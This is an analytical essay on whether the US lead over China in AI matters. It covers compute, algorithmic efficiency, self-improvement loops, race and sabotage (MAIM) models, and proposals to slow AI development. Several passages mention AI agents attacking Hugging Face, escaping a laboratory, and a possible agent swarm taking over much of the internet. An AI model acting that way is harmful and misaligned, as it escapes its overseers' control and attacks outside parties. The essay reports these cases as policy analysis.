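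The simulator is a virtual city in which software agents stand in for people. Its developers feed it data about individuals, groups and public services, give the agents values, and let the agents interact. Officials could test a policy in the simulation before imposing it on real people. The developers also hope that the AI will become more intelligent as it learns from the city it helps to run.

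Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. In March 2025, a BIGAI laboratory head said it contained millions of virtual people and could accurately work out how a society operates. CSET's account includes no independent test of the developers' claims. Wuhan's AI computing centre has reported serving 300 companies and helping to develop more than 200 applications, but those figures show only that it has customers.

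The project also looks small. In September 2024 the computing centre expanded to 400 petaflops, or 400 thousand trillion calculations per second. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals about 400 H100 chips. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were due to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025. On the same assumption, that citywide total equals about 30,000 H100s, around 1% of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Supporters could reply that their approach needs less computation, but the Chinese government still doesn't seem to have invested heavily in it.

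The developers could test the simulator fairly by publishing its predictions in advance, for instance of how people will respond to a new transport policy, and letting outsiders compare them with the results and with ordinary statistical forecasts. A simulator that passed would still fall well short of AGI, which would require the same system to handle unrelated tasks, but it could be dangerous without becoming AGI. Zhu says it can provide "early warning" and monitor population flow, and a police force could use a fairly crude version to decide whom to watch.

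### Cheaper methods

A follower can also keep building language models but train them with less computation by improving algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Compute efficiency, as Pilz and colleagues describe it, also counts cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar and better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third. If training a model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, matching its capability would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

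Researchers' estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The low figure comes from research on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about four times a year. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It tracks the models that needed the least training computation to reach each level of capability, and finds improvement of 16 to 60 times a year.

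That estimate may be too high. Newer models may have seen more questions like those in the benchmarks, and reasoning models do extra computation while answering that isn't counted as training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at "several times" a year, possibly ten times or more. It warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

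The two ends of the range also measure somewhat different things. The high estimate is for developers catching up, who can reuse proven methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI thinks most of the progress may come from better data, some of which a follower can buy or distill. A catch-up estimate therefore already includes some of the benefit of distillation, so an analyst who adds a separate allowance for it may count the same months twice.

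The effect on the lag depends on the two countries' computing power as well. Suppose the leader trains its best model with r times as much computation as the follower. The computation needed to reach that level falls by a factor of g each year, and the follower's own training budget grows by a factor of k. The follower then matches the model after

ln r / ln(g × k) years

The table uses the lowest and highest estimates of the American advantage in compute, 6 to 1 and 16 to 1, as proxies for r. For growing budgets, it sets k to 4.1, the rate for notable models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

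| Yearly fall in computation needed | Lag at 6:1, growing budget | Lag at 16:1, growing budget | Lag at 6:1, fixed budget | Lag at 16:1, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 13 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 60 times | 4 months | 6 months | 5 months | 8 months |

When budgets grow, estimates of efficiency that differ twentyfold change the lag by only a factor of about two. The 13 months in the first row happens to match the compute-only estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. If chip controls stopped the follower's budget from growing, the efficiency rate would matter much more, and at the lowest rate the lag would more than double.

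The rate also matters a great deal for threshold risks. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s today. A Chinese company can rent roughly 750 H100s abroad from one operator without an American licence. That many would be enough in about four and a half years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, or in 14 months if it fell 60-fold. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would eventually be unable to detect such training by monitoring large clusters.

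Efficient methods can bring a follower close to the leader, but they don't easily take it past. A catch-up rate applies only to levels that somebody has already reached. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes several efficient methods that Chinese companies have pushed hard because they lack chips. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token. DeepSeek has also reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Chinese companies often publish such work, so American companies can use it on far more chips.

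A country with few chips may also gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as the amount of computation grows. The first was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was a better balance between model size and training data. The finding is extrapolated from smaller experiments. If it holds, a developer limited to small training runs would improve more slowly than the usual estimates suggest.

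The clearest sign that better methods could make up for China's shortage of chips would be a Chinese model that matched a new American one on private tests, even though an audit showed that its training budget was much smaller. The Chinese model would have to appear too soon after the American one for its developer to have distilled the American model.

### Specialised systems

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how well specialized AI models perform. A biological design tool, for example, is trained on protein or DNA sequences and proposes new ones with a chosen property. It can be far smaller than a leading language model, so a follower might match the leader's tools without closing its lag in general-purpose AI. The best test of such a tool is whether the molecules it proposes work in a laboratory, though only a government could responsibly test dangerous ones.

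In self-driving cars, the United States has the advantage in software and China in hardware. Chan says the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in autonomous driving, and that American firms also build the best general models for robots. But these firms may struggle to produce as many machines as China does. The same split could matter in a drone war, where an army might prefer 10,000 adequate aircraft to 1,000 excellent ones.

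China's strength in robots is clearest in its factories. They installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about 54% of the world's total, according to *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report from the German think tank MERICS. Most are fixed machines that repeat a single task. In 2025 China also made about 12,800 humanoid robots, roughly 90% of global production. Its carmakers already build or buy many of the same parts, including batteries, cameras and laser sensors.

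These humanoids can't yet do much by themselves. Many of the machines that dance and kickbox in company videos follow a script or a remote human operator. Chang and colleagues also note that Chinese robot makers rely on Nvidia for chips and software, and that German and Japanese companies supply 90% of the special screws used for precise positioning.

Humanoid robots are also uneconomical so far. One typically costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities puts the break-even price at 160,000 yuan, which is two years of labour costs at 80,000 yuan a year. But the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At that efficiency, a robot would have to cost about 80,000 yuan to break even, unless it worked twice as many hours as a person.

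Production figures and subsidised sales could therefore rise for years without much progress in AI. More useful measures are how long a robot works in an unfamiliar factory before a person has to intervene, and whether customers order more once the subsidies end. Many of China's industrial robots use little or no advanced AI but already strengthen the country's manufacturing, and so its ability to make weapons.

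### "AI Plus" and Beijing's aims

A country can also accept second place in models and try to get more out of the ones it has. China's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. In its 2026 work report, the government called for expanding the programme and encouraging large-scale commercial use, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

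Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to boost many industries and that AGI is not their goal. He calls their approach "full-stack" because it covers everything from chips to applications. Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. This gives China good reason to compete on adoption, as Ding's theory also implies it should. Chan cites the popularity of Chinese open models as evidence that the approach is working, but downloads are weak evidence of economic benefit. A better sign would be faster growth in output per worker at companies that adopted AI than at similar ones that didn't.

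In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees that Beijing has other priorities. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”*, by contrast, concludes from scientific papers that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy" and that its scholars have a mandate to get there first.

Part of the dispute is about translation, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian thinks the ambiguity has narrowed, because the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and mentions general-purpose large models separately. She also notes that Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. But AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary.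 The consultancy Sinolytics says the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, although a Politburo meeting stressed its importance in April 2023.

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the evidence better than either of the stronger views. The government funds AGI research, but its firmest targets are for deploying AI. These priorities could change quickly if Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI was close.

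Beijing's aims are also an unreliable guide to what Chinese companies can do. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Both figures are self-reported. Qian points out that neither organisation mentioned "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term for AI that improves itself, although the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". A company that automates programming only to save money may still build a system that speeds up AI research.

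### Estimating the odds

For a new kind of AI to make the measured lag irrelevant, it has to work, the follower has to develop it first, and the leader has to be slow to copy it. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply them. With invented figures of 10%, 50% and 30% for the next five years, the result is 1.5%. The third figure would be low for a software-only method, since several laboratories copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. It would be higher for a method that needed a million robots or years of data from a whole city. Doubling it to 60% would raise the result to 3%.

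State spending on an approach should hardly change an analyst's estimate of whether it will work. Suppose the analyst gives the approach a 5% chance. If the state would fund it heavily in 90% of cases where it would work and 80% of cases where it wouldn't, news of the funding raises the estimate only to 5.6%. An independent test showing that the system can learn unfamiliar tasks as well as the best language models would be much stronger evidence. If the analyst would expect that result in half the cases where the approach works and only 2% of cases where it doesn't, the result would raise the estimate from 5% to 57%.

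Hannas and colleagues suggest that state support could repeat China's success with solar panels. But solar panels already worked when China began its push, so the main task was to make them better and cheaper. Nobody has yet shown that a brain-inspired or value-driven system can reach general intelligence.

Specialised machines and wide adoption already exist, so they need a different kind of estimate. Analysts have to estimate how much they add to a particular danger, such as the number of drones a country could build in a year, and the general lag helps little with this.

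CSET has long argued for systematic monitoring of Chinese research. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype "watchboard" to track China's progress towards general AI. Such a system would be most useful if it gave more weight to test results and decisions that commit scarce resources than to speeches and paper counts. Chips are scarce in China, so if DeepSeek or Zhipu moved most of its training compute from language models to robots or brain-inspired systems, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in direction than a new action plan.

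## Whether a lead grows, and how both sides react to it

A seven-month lead could matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic hopes democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China. Some people go further and think a small lead could become decisive, meaning nobody could catch up or resist. This would require the leader's AI to make its researchers more productive, and the better AI they build to raise their productivity again, so the gains compound. The follower would also have to be unable to copy those gains fast enough to keep up, and the leader would have to turn its better models into military or economic power before others could respond.

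### How much AI speeds up research

AI already does a lot of the work in the leading laboratories. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other figures. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers whom METR surveyed thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview estimated that it made workers about four times as productive. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

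None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. AI models also help with some tasks more than others. They beat people at optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

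Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress and had not found one. But its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Both statements could be true if the speed-up is less than twofold or too recent to count as sustained.

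### A seven-month lag at different speeds

Suppose the follower is seven months behind and both countries are advancing at the same pace. Then AI suddenly makes the leader's research two or four times as fast, while the follower's pace stays the same. The first number in each cell of the table is the lag as researchers usually measure it, which is how many months ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The second is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level.

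| Months since the speed-up | Leader at the follower's pace | Leader twice as fast | Leader four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
| 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 14 | 7 / 28 |
| 12 | 7 / 7 | 9.5 / 19 | 10.8 / 43 |
| 24 | 7 / 7 | 15.5 / 31 | 19.8 / 79 |

If the leader is k times as fast as the follower, the second number after t months is 7 + (k − 1)t.

The measured lag doesn't change for the first seven months after the leader speeds up, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before then. By the end of those seven months, a leader moving four times as fast is 28 months of the follower's work ahead. A government that watched only the published lag would miss this. Measuring the capability gap on a given date would reveal it sooner, but only if testers had access to the leader's newest models.

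If AI speeds up both sides' research equally, the follower's lag gets shorter. Seven months of work at the old pace takes three and a half months at double the pace, and less than two at four times the pace. The lead therefore grows only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's.

### Whether the gains compound

The table assumes a single speed-up that stays constant. The gains compound only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

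Tom Cunningham of METR and his eight co-authors, most of them economists, model this as a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more research, which produces better algorithms. They multiply three numbers to get the strength of the loop:

strength = (return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability)

Each number is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of these numbers is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no more chips or people. If it is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs keep growing.

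The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to derive a value of 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability. With those values, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5). Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6.

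A loop of that strength still helps the leader. If extra chips or staff produce an initial gain, that gain leads to a second 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on. The gains eventually add up to about two and a half times the initial one. The leader's advantage in chips would therefore produce a larger lead than without the loop, though the lead would not keep growing by itself.

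The conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself depends heavily on uncertain numbers. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency across all of training improves tenfold each year. If that is right and their other values stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and an increase of 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. They regard their calculation as very rough and think the 9% figure has been rising.

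A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and the parts it improves least would then slow the whole process. Some improvements have a natural limit as well. If the low-level programs that run on the chips are already 50% efficient, their efficiency can at most double.

Progress could also be very uneven. AI might improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at work that is hard to judge. The leader would then have excellent automated researchers but only slightly better military planners.

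### Keeping the gains and using them

Followers have copied the leader's gains quite successfully so far. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to 80,000 Hours, that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. But a follower has to be able to query a model to distill it, and in November Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. If Anthropic kept using its newest models for research during the pause, it could improve them further while Chinese developers had only the older ones to learn from. A follower with fewer chips would also have fewer automated researchers and could run fewer experiments.

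Secrecy has drawbacks for the leader too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself weakens that loop, and its researchers can still leave or have their work stolen.

Turning a lead into power is the least certain step. Cyber attackers could use a better model almost at once, but armed forces need years to reorganise around new technology. The United States won few concessions even in the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and says that people who argue it would overlook factories, energy, logistics and alliances. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

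Evidence from 2026 suggests that a lead is more likely to grow somewhat than to become decisive. However, governments and companies may act as if it could become decisive, and a race for a decisive lead can be dangerous even if nobody can gain one.

### When rivals are close

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

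Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It has a reason to do that if

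s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to a level of Δ/e before its rival has a reason to undercut it. The table shows the lowest risk of disaster the leader can achieve this way.

| Leader's advantage, Δ | Risk at full enmity (e = 1) | Risk at half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

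Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader with a big advantage can be careful and still win, while one with a small advantage takes very large risks. They also found that the race can become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If two teams know that they are almost level, each can see that a small cut in safety might decide the race. Published estimates of the lag could increase the danger by giving teams this information.

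The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the race has one winner and a definite finish, that every precaution slows a team down, and that the teams can't make an agreement. Real companies sometimes gain from safety, since customers don't want AI agents that attack outsiders. A country that comes second may still be able to build and use powerful AI.

If the model is roughly right, a lead over China does not by itself make American companies careful, because their closest rivals are usually one another. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. These companies may feel less enmity towards each other than towards China, but a company a year ahead of China and a month ahead of its nearest American competitor still has a reason to cut corners on safety.

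### When the follower is far behind

In the race model, a larger lead is safer, but the model leaves out what a losing country might do to stop the winner. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. The state could start with spying, then use covert cyber attacks to ruin training runs. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or bomb data centres.

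*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which neither country rushes to build overwhelmingly powerful AI because each expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make the standoff more stable, it proposes measures such as having governments explain how they might escalate, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

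On this view, a follower is most likely to attack if it believes its lag is about to become permanent. A country might tolerate a seven-month lag for years, then panic at a report that its rival's research had become four times as fast. Because the measured lag would not change for the first seven months after the speed-up, the country might have to decide whether to attack based on rumours and intelligence reports.

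Critics doubt that states could correctly judge when to act against a rival's AI project. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better algorithm. A state might therefore miss a real attempt at dominance or attack a project that posed no such threat.

The nuclear comparison is also loose. In a nuclear standoff, each side holds back because attacking would lead to its own destruction. Under MAIM, the follower has to attack first, in peacetime, and risk retaliation. The attack might also achieve little, because the leader could keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere and start again in another data centre. These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but a frightened government might attempt sabotage anyway.

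The "commanding lead" that Anthropic hopes for therefore looks safe in the race model but possibly dangerous under MAIM. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained such a lead. That probably depends on what China expected the United States to do with it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's confidence in its claims about US-China competition to religious dogma.

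### How much the lead lets democracies slow down

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. His September essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

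He writes that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them, so he also wants to make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

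If the leader stops and the follower continues at its old pace, a seven-month lead lasts seven months. If the leader slows to half the follower's pace, the lead lasts 14 months, and at three-quarters it lasts 28. In general, a lead of τ months lasts τ/(1 − p) months, where p is the leader's pace as a fraction of the follower's.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, but according to Freedom Bunker, he says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Even if democracies spent their whole lead on safety, the delay would usually last less than a year before China built a dangerous model. To get a second year, they would need a longer lead or China's cooperation.

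A leader that slows down might lose less of its lead if the follower depends on it. mtslive's *America First* asks whether slowing American models alone would be enough to slow Chinese ones, since many people say that Chinese developers copy them. Suppose half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. If the leader cuts its pace by half, the follower's pace falls by a quarter, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months, compared with 14 if the follower didn't slow at all. The follower could keep learning for some time from models already on sale, though, so its slowdown would come later.

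At the end of November, Amodei made a more specific proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, except in safety research (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Even the longest initial waiting period would shrink the lead slowly. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes six months and all research stops during the waiting period. A 60-day wait would reduce the leader's pace to three-quarters of normal, so a seven-month lead would last 28 months. A 90-day wait would reduce the pace to two-thirds, and the same lead would last 21 months. In practice the lead should shrink more slowly, because researchers could keep working with older models. But a regulator could extend the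 wait, and would have to decide how much of the lead to give up.

Anthropic's six-week delay sets the United States back even less, because the national lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, and others are still releasing models. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Other safety rules add more expense than delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, a rule that made training 10% more expensive would shorten the US lead by about two to four weeks. A company could also avoid that delay by paying for the extra compute, but it can't pay to shorten a compulsory wait.

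President Trump rejects a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). No lead would be long enough to make up for a permanent American ban, so the ban would need China's agreement or some way to stop China.

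The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

### How large a lead is enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard several people say that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she suspects that many of them would always want a larger one.

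The public discussion in the summer of 2026 supports her. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China second and "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). A month later, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's model was about five months behind. Some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and Washington had not relaxed then either.

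Qian argues that fear of China catching up is greater than the measured gap justifies. People who know that Chinese models trail may still fear that China's other strengths will soon let it catch up, or that, given those strengths, the frontier is the one advantage the United States must not lose. Qian asks whether each of these strengths could change progress at the frontier during a slowdown, and answers "not much" for talent and electricity.

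Qian's evidence on talent is fairly strong. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for researchers to experiment with. On data, Qian points out that having a large amount of raw text is now less useful. She cites an estimate that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute used for pretraining would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share used for post-training would rise from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

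Some of the fear is more reasonable than Qian's account suggests. Public tests can miss unreleased models, China has been closer to the United States in cyber than in general ability, and theft could suddenly eliminate a lead. These are reasons to leave a margin for error, and setting that margin lets people say when the lead is large enough. If a slowdown would set the United States back six months and the estimate of its lead could be wrong by three months, an estimated lead of nine months would be enough to stay ahead. Without a figure like this, people can use "get ahead first" to justify putting off regulation forever, as Qian fears.

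### China's response and the autumn talks

Chinese state media saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China behind. The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, wrote that the plan was meant to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Stalin was similarly suspicious of the American proposal for international control of atomic weapons. China has some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to cooperate with it on safety while denying it chips and enlarging the lead.

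Amodei's language may also make an agreement harder to reach. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". Falcucci thinks Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but would put more emphasis on the dangers that both countries face. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though the study didn't examine how political leaders respond.

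It is uncertain whether China would slow down if the United States did. Chinese officials want both faster development and tighter control, and experts such as Zhipu's Tang Jie already fear that the gap may be widening. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the belief that China would race ahead "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Beijing's emphasis on using AI throughout the economy partly supports his view. But a follower has an obvious reason to keep going while the leader waits, and the United States has never slowed down to see how China would respond.

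American companies want the two governments to try to reach an agreement. Anthropic has called for coordinated pacing that outsiders can verify, and OpenAI's chief scientist has also supported coordinating a slowdown, according to the Center for American Progress. Each country would have to check what the other was training. The follower would also want assurance that the agreement would not keep it behind permanently.

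The talks that began in the autumn have a more modest aim. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

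An incident channel between the United States and China can be useful whatever the size of the lead, and neither country has to slow down to use it. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing decided that the attack was deliberate.
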